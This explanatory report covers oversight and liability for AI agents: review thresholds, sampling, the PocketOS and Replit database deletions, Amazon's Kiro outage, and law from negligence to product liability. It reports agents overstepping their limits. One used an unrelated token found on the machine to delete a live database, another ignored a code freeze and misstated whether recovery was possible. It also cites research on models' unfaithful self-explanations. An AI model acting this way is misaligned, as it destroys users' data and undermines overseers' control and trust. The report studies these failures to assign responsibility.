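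It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy came out of a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers. Sasha Levin promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it. A sign-off can't prove that somebody read the code, but it removes the excuse that nobody was responsible. GitHub's rule adds another reviewer. The retailer could use both for its refund tool, with the engineer who directed the agent signing the change and Priya approving it.

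Similarly, a lawyer who signs a filing under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and then defended the citations. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. ChatGPT was a chatbot here, not an agent, but the duty to check doesn't depend on how the text was produced.

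Professionals seem to want clarity about who owns a decision. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. They were generally comfortable using a language model when a person clearly owned the decision and could justify it, and they hesitated when it was unclear who owned the outcome. One engineer said, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." An engineer who is asked to sign forty changes in an afternoon can't do that. Whether the engineer or the company would have to pay for a defect is a separate legal question.

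### How much review a target needs

A company can't have a person examine everything closely, so it has to choose what she sees. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to work out how much review is enough. They work mostly at Scale AI, a company that provides data and evaluations for AI. In their method, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts results above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

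*share accepted without review × success rate of those cases + share sent for review × success rate after review*

Suppose the retailer's agent closes 1,000 complaints. The retailer accepts 700 without review, and 95% of those are right. A person reviews the other 300 and gets 90% of them right. In total, 665 + 270 = 935 cases are correct, or 93.5%.

The researchers tried the method on 750 medical audit cases. In each case, an agent read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each of 16 systems, the researchers used half the cases to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. A system counted as meeting the target only if the test cases gave statistical evidence that it did, so an average just above the target wasn't enough.

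Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews in 10,000 audits. By the formula above, if the cases had been chosen at random, a person would have had to review roughly 48% for either system, allowing for the five-point safety margin the researchers used to set the threshold. Both systems' stated confidence therefore helped to find the wrong answers, but Sonnet 5's helped more.

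These percentages assume that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, which nobody measured. If the agent was already right in half the cases sent to a reviewer, and she fixed 39% of the rest, as in the silent-defect experiment, about 70% would end up right. In the retailer's example, this would reduce overall reliability from 93.5% to 87.5%. In the medical study, the assumption also meant that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. A 76% target still leaves almost a quarter of the cases wrong, which would be far too many for refunds.

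The method is still useful because it makes a company state these assumptions. Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still meet its target. The company can compare that rate with its own reviewers' record. A result applies only to the agent, tools and kind of case in the test, so the retailer needs to run the cases again if it changes the model.

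### Accepting refunds by sample

The retailer makes about 100 small refunds a day without prior approval. Nobody has time to review all of them afterwards, but a random sample can show roughly how many are wrong.

Suppose the agent has made 10,000 refunds over 100 days, and an employee checks 300 of them, chosen at random, against the complaints and order records. At $2 a check, this costs $600. She finds no errors. If 1% of all the refunds were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out only error rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so an error rate just under 1% is still possible. That would be about 100 wrong refunds in 10,000.

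For a sample with no errors, dividing three by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. The limit is higher if the sample contains an error.

| Refunds checked | Errors found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Wrong refunds in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | about 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 0 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 300 | 1 | about 1.6% | about 160 |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0.1% | about 10 |

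The retailer has to decide beforehand which of these limits it can accept. If the average refund is $60, 100 wrong refunds would cost about $6,000, and ten times as many checks would cost an extra $5,400. The larger sample would hardly pay for itself unless the errors also seriously harmed customers.

The calculation assumes the employee recognises every error she sees. If she caught only 39% of them, a clean sample of 300 would be compatible with an error rate of about 2.5%, or 250 wrong refunds. The retailer can measure her catch rate by planting errors, as it does for its team leaders.

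It also assumes errors are independent. If the agent has misread the returns policy for one brand of kettle, it will probably get all those refunds wrong, and a sample from a week without kettle returns won't reveal the mistake. Chatrath and colleagues warn that cases from the same customer, account or site don't count as separate evidence in the usual way. The retailer should sample from the whole period. If the employee finds an error, she should look for others of the same kind before accepting the rest.

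Even a good random sample can miss rare, large refunds. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 refunds were for about $1,500 each, and a team leader approved them. There is about a 54% chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none of them. If all 20 were wrong, they would cost the company about $30,000 but add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. Checking all 20 and using the random sample for the small refunds would solve this problem. Chatrath and colleagues likewise let a company set a separate limit on severe losses, because a single success rate counts small and disastrous errors the same.

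Batch runs need their own check because there may be too few to sample. A run that refunds 400 customers, for example, may be the only one that month. After each run, the finance manager should compare the payment company's records with the list she approved, checking the number of payments, the total and any that failed.

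## Finding out what happened and who must answer for it

When an agent does harm despite human oversight, the company has to find out how it happened before it can decide who should answer for it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The founder blamed two of his suppliers, and the chief executive of one of them blamed a "rogue customer AI". Boran (2026) reports in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS’s database, not the AI* that the most viral response on social media called the disaster "100% this guy's fault", meaning the founder's. Each explanation has some evidence behind it but leaves out something that the others include.

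### The record a review needs

A reviewer should be able to use logs to trace a harmful change in the company's systems back to the request that started the work. The runtime and the outside services should write these logs, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to change them. Otherwise, an agent that wipes a server may also delete the logs. The company should copy the logs before it restores anything, because a restore can overwrite them.

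The table below compares what such a record should contain with what is public about PocketOS. Most of the public information comes from two posts. Crane, the founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

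| What the record should contain | What is public about PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Who set the task, and in what words | A routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the product; Crane doesn't quote the instructions |
| Whose authority the agent used | An access token that Crane had created to manage web addresses |
| What the agent proposed | A command to delete one storage volume, which both companies have published |
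| What a person saw before the command ran | Crane mentions no request for approval, but doesn't say whether such requests were switched on |
| Who or what approved it | Railway's system accepted the token and asked for no confirmation; any decision in the coding tool is unknown |
| What ran | The published command |
| Which versions and settings were in use | The model was Claude Opus 4.6, in the coding tool Cursor; the version of Cursor and its approval setting are unknown |
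| What changed | The live data disappeared, and its backups no longer appeared on Railway's screens |

The record should have separate entries for what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer approved and what the software did, because these can differ. For example, if a reviewer named Maria reduces a proposed refund but a software fault sends the original amount, a log that contains only "refund approved by Maria" makes the error look like hers.

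Investigators need to know which settings were in force at the time of an incident, because vendors change them. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on 22 May and made an automated reviewer the recommended default a week later. Anyone who investigated the April deletion by opening Cursor in June would have seen different options from the ones PocketOS had.

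### The agent's own explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent quoted a rule against guessing, listed other rules it had broken, and said it had assumed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession and puts it "on the record, in writing". The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent apologised, but the text Crane published contains no apology.

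An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The language model writes the explanation as new text, based on the conversation so far and the question, and has no separate record of its reasons to consult. If an angry user asks why it broke the rules, it is likely to list broken rules whether or not they played any part in its decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model can give a plausible explanation that leaves out what actually influenced its answer. They gave models sample questions arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The experiment used older models that answered questions without tools, so it doesn't show how often current agents give wrong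 explanations for actions such as a deletion.

A reviewer can still use the parts of the PocketOS text that she can check. She can look for the quoted rule in the project's files, search the instructions for a request to delete anything, and see from the log whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. She can't check the agent's claim that it "guessed". If the agent wrote down a plan before it ran the command, that plan is better evidence than the later answer, although it may not be complete either.

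An agent can also be wrong about how to repair the damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had already described a rollback that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. After an incident, people should take advice about recovery from the company that runs the storage.

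### What happened at PocketOS

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The agent was working in staging when its credentials didn't match what the system expected. It looked for another way in and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a command that deleted the volume holding the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

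Railway confirms the most important parts of this version of events. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway's software deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had called an older part of Railway's API, which did not have this delay.

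The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane claims that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full power. Abdelwahab says Railway offered single-project tokens that a customer could limit to one environment, but the page for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. If that is right, Crane could have created a token that worked only in staging. He probably couldn't have created an ordinary token that managed only web addresses, because the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where they work, and only Railway's system for outside applications offered permissions for particular kinds of action.

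Nobody has publicly explained how the command got through Cursor. A May version of Cursor's *Terminal* describes a default sandbox, a restricted environment that runs commands without network access. Even with network access on, Cursor's default list of allowed sites did not include Railway's. If PocketOS had used these defaults, the command should have failed, and Cursor should have asked a person before running it outside the sandbox.

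Somebody may have approved the command, or an earlier choice may have exempted commands of that type. PocketOS may have allowed all network access or chosen "Run Everything", which a reply on Cursor's support forum described in March as not recommended. The sandbox may also have failed. Even if a log showed "Run Everything", that wouldn't prove anyone chose it deliberately. In the same forum thread, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, a user warned that a notification offering to approve everything was easy to mistake for an announcement. That notification appeared with a different model from the one PocketOS used, but the investigator would still have to ask who changed the setting and what they saw.

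### Whether PocketOS got its data back

On Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was missing everything since then. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. The Indian Express described a partial restore with significant gaps, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months.

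Later statements supersede these reports. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery to ABC, and Abdelwahab states that the customer is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement and calls the recovery "apparently" full. The earlier reports match what Crane knew on Saturday, so PocketOS probably lost access to recent data for about two days and then got it back. No independent party seems to have checked that every record returned.

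The disagreement about backups has a similar explanation. Crane couldn't reach a recent backup and suspected that Railway had none. He quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway did have disaster backups at another site, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the screen.

Crane and Cooper both say the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the two days was spent reaching somebody who knew that recovery was possible. Crane's account of that delay is not entirely consistent. He quotes a public reply from Cooper, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", but later in the same post complains that Cooper has not personally responded in public. Either way, a company that depends on a cloud provider should find out before an incident whom to call and which backups the provider holds.

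The recovery didn't undo the harm to customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were still being charged although their accounts were missing from the restored database. Entries made over the weekend may also have needed merging with the recovered data.

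Secondary reports can also confuse the parties. Leib once calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and describes Railway's new safeguards as ones that Cursor now uses. Cursor and Railway are separate companies, so a reader who believed this would hold one responsible for the other's product.

### What each company could have prevented

A simple test is to change one control, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether PocketOS would still have lost its data.

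Railway had the most reliable control. Its website delayed deletions by 48 hours, and if its API had done the same, Crane could have reversed the command regardless of what the agent intended or who had approved it. The database might still have gone offline for a while. Because Railway already had this safeguard, it is hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it. Crane argues that he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do, and Railway's criticism of its token page supports him. But a token that could change a company's web addresses was already worth protecting. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup with another provider, which could have spared the rental firms much of that Saturday's disruption, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

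Cursor could have stopped the command by asking a person for approval first, if that person had refused. The public evidence doesn't show whether it asked, and this is the largest gap in that evidence. Cursor says it has since added an option, available from 1 October, that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside its project. This might have kept the agent from finding the token if the file was outside the project, but the option is off by default, and Cursor doesn't connect it with PocketOS.

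Anthropic could have made the deletion less likely, but not impossible, by training Claude to report a credential problem instead of working around it. If a model worked around such a problem in only one task in 10,000, and companies gave it 100,000 comparable tasks a day, it would still do so about ten times a day. Anthropic also had no control over the token or Railway's API.

All five of Crane's demands concern suppliers. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, tokens with narrower permissions, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times, and safeguards that don't depend on instructions to the model. In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, genxjamerican (2026) accepts that Cursor, Anthropic and Railway share the blame, but objects that Crane leaves himself out. The criticism is fair, because the demands don't explain what PocketOS will do differently. Crane did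 advise Railway's other customers to take two steps that PocketOS also needed to take, which were to check their tokens and keep a second copy of their data.

### How companies responded in other cases

In a post of 20 July 2025 quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the agent's deletion of Lemkin's database "Unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Masad didn't describe the deletion as the customer's mistake, although Lemkin had been using the product for a live business. Lemkin writes on SaaStr that the development version and the live product shared one database, which his team had never suspected. The agent also kept changing code after Lemkin had ordered a freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

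Lemkin did the immediate repair himself, and Replit changed the product. Fortune reports that the company introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's documentation now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. Separating the databases addresses the cause better than another warning would have, because it works even if the agent disobeys instructions.

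Amazon, by contrast, blamed human error after the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that its coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at its cloud business, AWS, the previous December. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon said an employee had configured access controls wrongly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected only one service, for tracking costs, in one region.

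Both explanations can be true, since the wrong permissions may have allowed the deletion and the agent still chose to carry it out. A review that stops at "human error" doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the environment or why one person's mistake was enough to let it. Amazon seems to have seen the second problem, because it added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to blame the permissions. But it made the tool, deployed it and owned the infrastructure, so whichever explanation is right, it was responsible for explaining the failure, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat.

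OpenAI's Medicare incident raises the question of when the people affected should find out. The access to Medicare, a public health insurance programme, happened on 18 June 2026. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. These dates don't show when OpenAI itself found out, so they aren't enough to judge whether it delayed telling the government. An incident record should therefore state when the action happened, when somebody first recognised it as a problem, and when the company told those affected. Without the second date, nobody can tell slow detection from slow disclosure, which need different remedies.

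In the PocketOS case, Railway explained the technical cause, restored the data and changed its API. In its post, it acknowledged gaps in the product but didn't apologise to PocketOS or the rental firms. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" implies that the problem began with the customer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Leib had asked both for comment. An agent's confession can't replace an apology from any of these companies, because the agent has no customers to repay and no business it could promise to run differently.

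### Rules for deciding who answers

The simplest rule is that the deployer answers for the failure. The rental firms had bought a service from PocketOS, had probably never heard of Railway's API, and needed one company to explain the loss and help them. The rule also stops a business from keeping the savings from an agent while sending customers to a chain of suppliers when the agent fails. But if only the deployer is responsible, Railway has less reason to fix a weakness that no one else can.

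Another rule is to hold the person who approved the action responsible. That person is easy to identify, and may be more careful knowing they might have to explain the decision. The rule works when the approver had the facts, the time and the authority to refuse. It doesn't identify anyone responsible when nobody approved the action, as may have happened at PocketOS, and it can hide failures by the people who designed the approval process.

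A third rule, which Mark Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, places responsibility on whoever accepts another's output. Burgess develops it in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* from promise theory, which describes cooperation between independent actors. People, companies and programs can all be agents in this theory, and each can promise only its own behaviour. The sender of a request can't guarantee that the receiver will act on it. The receiver decides whether to accept, so responsibility for that decision moves to the receiver.

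At PocketOS, the model proposed a command, and Cursor's software accepted it and sent it to Railway. On this view, Cursor is responsible for acting on the proposal, however bad it was, and Railway is responsible for allowing the request. This principle usefully rules out two common excuses, that the model told the software to do it and that the request had a valid token.

The principle is less clear about who answers in the end. Burgess also gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility, and argues that a customer who accepts a tool's terms takes on the risk of using it, except for serious bugs. Railway's API did what its designers intended, so its missing delay might not count as a bug. Under the principle, Railway could therefore be responsible for accepting the command, but most of the responsibility could still return to PocketOS. Burgess expects that investigators will rarely find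 a single culprit and will more often need a compromise between several parties. The principle also depends on the receiver having a real chance to refuse. A company has that chance because it can program its API to delay deletions, but a tired employee who receives her fiftieth request of the day has much less of one.

Under a fourth rule, each party answers for the controls it could reasonably have used to prevent the incident, given what it knew. This rule fits the PocketOS incident best, because it explains why Railway had to fix its API and PocketOS had to protect its token. Its weakness is hindsight. After an incident, almost any missing control looks obvious, and each party can name one that somebody else should have had. A reviewer can reduce this bias by asking whether a party already knew of the danger or used the control elsewhere. Railway clearly did the latter, because it already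 had a delay on its website.

These rules address different questions, so a company can combine them. The deployer should answer to the people harmed, since they can't be expected to investigate its suppliers. Each supplier should in turn answer for the controls it ran. Inside a company, the approver should answer for her decision and the owner for the conditions in which she made it. These rules don't settle who must pay, which is a legal question.

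### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident over which they had only limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which investigators and the press concentrated on the operators' errors although the design of the systems had shaped what the operators could see and do.

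A company can easily blame a reviewer for approving an agent's harmful action when the approval process it designed is at fault. In Anthropic's experiment, about six in seven testers approved the planted command. If a company's reviewers did no better, the control would usually fail, and replacing a reviewer who had approved a harmful command would achieve little, because most replacements would have approved it too.

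Adding another reviewer helps less than it seems. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as those testers did, and decided independently, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). In practice, each may rely on the other, so the figure could be lower. This estimate doesn't show that Amazon's peer review will fail, because that review covers access to live systems, where a colleague may have more time to think than the testers had. But Amazon should measure whether the review works before it blames a second employee for missing something.

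The catch rates don't excuse every approver, because a company's own reviewers may do much better than the testers. Suppose the retailer's team leaders refuse 45 of 50 fake refund requests of a certain type. If Maria approves a real request of that type with the same warning in front of her, she has departed from what her colleagues normally do, and it is reasonable to ask her why. If they refuse only seven of 50, the owner should explain relying on the review at all. Planted tests therefore let the retailer tell a personal mistake from a badly designed control before anybody is in trouble.

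Elish's idea also fits some people better than others. Crane founded PocketOS and created the token himself, so he had far more power over the risk than an employee who clicks "Approve". Asking him to answer for the token and the backups doesn't make him a crumple zone, but calling the deletion entirely his fault comes closer, since he couldn't see that Railway's API lacked the deletion delay its website had. Amazon's phrase "human error" puts an unnamed employee at greater risk of becoming a crumple zone, because it draws attention to the configuration mistake and away from the product and the process around it.

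### When everyone is responsible

Dividing responsibility fairly can result in nobody acting. If an investigation assigns a quarter of the blame to each of four companies, each can accept the finding and wait for the others to act, and the people harmed have to argue with four companies instead of one. This is the best argument for the simpler rule that the deployer always answers for the harm, even when it could not have prevented it.

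PocketOS came close to this situation on the Saturday. Crane was describing the failures of Cursor and Railway, Railway's staff couldn't say whether they could recover the data, and the rental firms had customers waiting at their counters. Crane still rebuilt the bookings with the rental firms, which was the part of the work only PocketOS could do. The firms couldn't wait for the argument to end, and he could help them without accepting all the blame.

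After an incident, companies should assign duties instead of shares of blame. Each duty needs one responsible company, one named person there and a deadline. The company best placed to restore the data should start at once, even if another company caused the loss, and they can argue about the cost afterwards. A duty to prevent a repeat ends only when somebody has tested the new control. Railway, for example, could show that a deletion sent with an old token now waits 48 hours and that the customer can cancel it.

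The table below applies this to PocketOS. It separates each party's part in causing the deletion from its duties, because the two don't always match. For example, only Railway could restore the data, even though it didn't choose to delete the database. The entries for PocketOS and Cursor depend partly on the missing approval setting. PocketOS has more to explain if Cursor asked for approval and somebody at PocketOS clicked "Run", while Cursor has more to explain if its sandbox failed to block a command it should have blocked.

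| Party | Part in the cause | Duty to repair | Duty to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept a powerful token where the agent could find it, and had no recent backup that it could reach itself | Explain the loss to the rental firms, and correct their bookings and charges | Keep such tokens away from agents, store a backup with another provider, and record who chooses the agent's approval setting |
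| Cursor | Its software ran the command; whether it asked a person first is unknown | Help PocketOS establish which settings and approvals applied | Make sure that deletions on live systems need a person's approval, and test that the sandbox blocks them |
| Anthropic | Its model chose a deletion that, by Crane's account, nobody had requested | Help investigate the model's behaviour if PocketOS shares the logs | Train and test models to report an access problem instead of looking for other credentials |
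| Railway | Its API deleted the volume at once, without the delay used on its website, and its token page didn't make the scope clear | Restore the data, which it did about two days later | Delay every deletion, as it now does, make narrow tokens the easy choice, and tell customers how to get emergency help |

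## Who bears the loss under law, contracts and insurance

A person who loses money because of an agent can't sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. She will usually claim against the deployer, because she dealt with that company and may not know who supplied its software. If the deployer has to pay, it can try to recover the money from its vendor or its insurer. The rules vary by country, by American state and by the kind of loss.

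Suppose the retailer also sells coffee machines to businesses. A café chain orders 40 of them for new branches, and the retailer's agent cancels the order after confusing it with another customer's. Nobody notices until the delivery date, so the branches open late and the chain loses $500,000 in profit. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, which limits the claims the chain can bring.

### Negligence

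Negligence is harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. According to *AB 316*, a California Legislature bill analysis, everyone in California is responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

A mistake by the agent doesn't prove that the retailer was careless. The café chain would have to show what a careful company would have done differently, such as requiring approval before the agent cancelled a large order. The retailer's authority record is evidence of care if its limits are sensible, but a test in which team leaders approved most of the planted errors is evidence that the retailer knew its approvals were weak.

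The café chain may also struggle to claim for negligence, because courts in California and many other states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and usually leave such losses to the contract if the parties have one. A customer knocked over by a delivery robot wouldn't face this restriction.

The team leader who approved the cancellation would probably not pay. Under US state common law, an employer is liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work. An outsider can often sue the employee as well, but the company usually has more money. In California, section 2802 of the Labor Code also requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their job.

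Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by the bill AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section covers the model developer and the vendor as well as the deployer. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The section doesn't make any of them automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence about what caused the loss, whether it was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault. The retailer couldn't defend itself by saying the agent cancelled the order on its own, but it could argue that the chain ignored two emails about the cancellation, or that a fault in the vendor's software matched the wrong customer to the order.

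### What the agent tells customers

A company may also have to pay because a customer believed false information from its software. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated this policy, but an employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

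Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the company had made it negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had proved all five. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

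Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

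The case supports the view that a deployer is responsible for its software's statements, but it is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. The chatbot only gave advice, so the decision doesn't settle who pays when an agent moves money or cancels an order. The decision doesn't consider the chatbot's supplier either.

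If another court followed the same reasoning, customers would have to show that they relied on what the agent said, which would limit many claims against the retailer. Suppose the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a sofa, when the policy allows 30. If that promise led her to buy the sofa or to keep it past day 30, she has a good argument. If she asked on day 45, she had already missed the deadline, so believing the agent probably caused her no loss.

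### Contracts that software makes

An agent can also commit the deployer to a contract. In the United States, the main rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form. Its term "electronic agent" means a program or other automated tool that acts without a person reviewing each action, so it covers ordinary ordering software as well as AI agents.

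Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A company therefore can't escape a purchase merely by showing that nobody approved it. South Africa has a similar rule. Under Acts Online's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, 2002* (2002), a company that uses an electronic agent is presumed to be bound, with some exceptions, whether or not it reviewed the agent's actions or the terms.

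The drafters of the American act assumed that software would follow its programming. In their comments, they said that programs might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

Section 10 of the act covers errors, but it protects people more than the companies whose agents they deal with. Suppose a café owner types 11 instead of 1 when ordering coffee machines from the retailer's agent. She can cancel the effect of her mistake if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also tell the retailer promptly when she learns of the error, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the machines, and not have benefited from having them. The retailer can't remove this right in its terms. It can avoid most such disputes by showing her the quantity and price and asking her to confirm them.

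The same protection doesn't apply if the retailer's purchasing agent orders 4,000 kettles from a supplier instead of 400, because no individual made the mistake. Section 10 leaves that case mainly to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. A court may release the retailer from the order if the supplier knew or should have known it was wrong, for example because the retailer had never bought more than 500. If the order looked normal, the retailer will probably have to pay for it or negotiate with the supplier.

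Contract law also gives the café chain its best claim, because the retailer had agreed to deliver 40 machines and didn't. The chain wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, although it would have to prove its lost profit and show that such a loss was foreseeable when the parties made the contract. The contract may also limit what the retailer owes.

### Product liability in the European Union

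Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older directive still covers earlier products.

The defendant is usually the manufacturer, so the firm that built a support agent is more exposed than the shop that uses it. A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it. Manufacturers can't exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

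Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes, except damage to the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| Destroyed or corrupted personal data, such as family photographs | Yes, if the owner doesn't use the data for business |
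| Lost business data | No |
| Purely financial loss, such as a missing refund or lost profit | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | No, not in themselves |

A family whose photographs an agent deleted could therefore claim, but a European company in PocketOS's position could not. The café chain's claim would fail both because it isn't an individual and because it has lost only profit. For most of the harm that business agents do, the directive will matter less than contract law and national negligence rules.

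The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability there is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. They also tend to reject product liability claims for purely financial loss.

### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's own liability

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, may show when an injured person can sue the vendor directly. Workday sells human resources software, including tools that screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

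American employment laws restrict employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The relevant federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Here "agent" has its older legal meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf, so it refers to Workday, not its software.

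Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the rejection of candidates. By contrast, a spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removed everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

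Lin also gave the example of a vendor that deliberately sells a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the screening. If the vendor weren't liable either, it seemed that nobody would be.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

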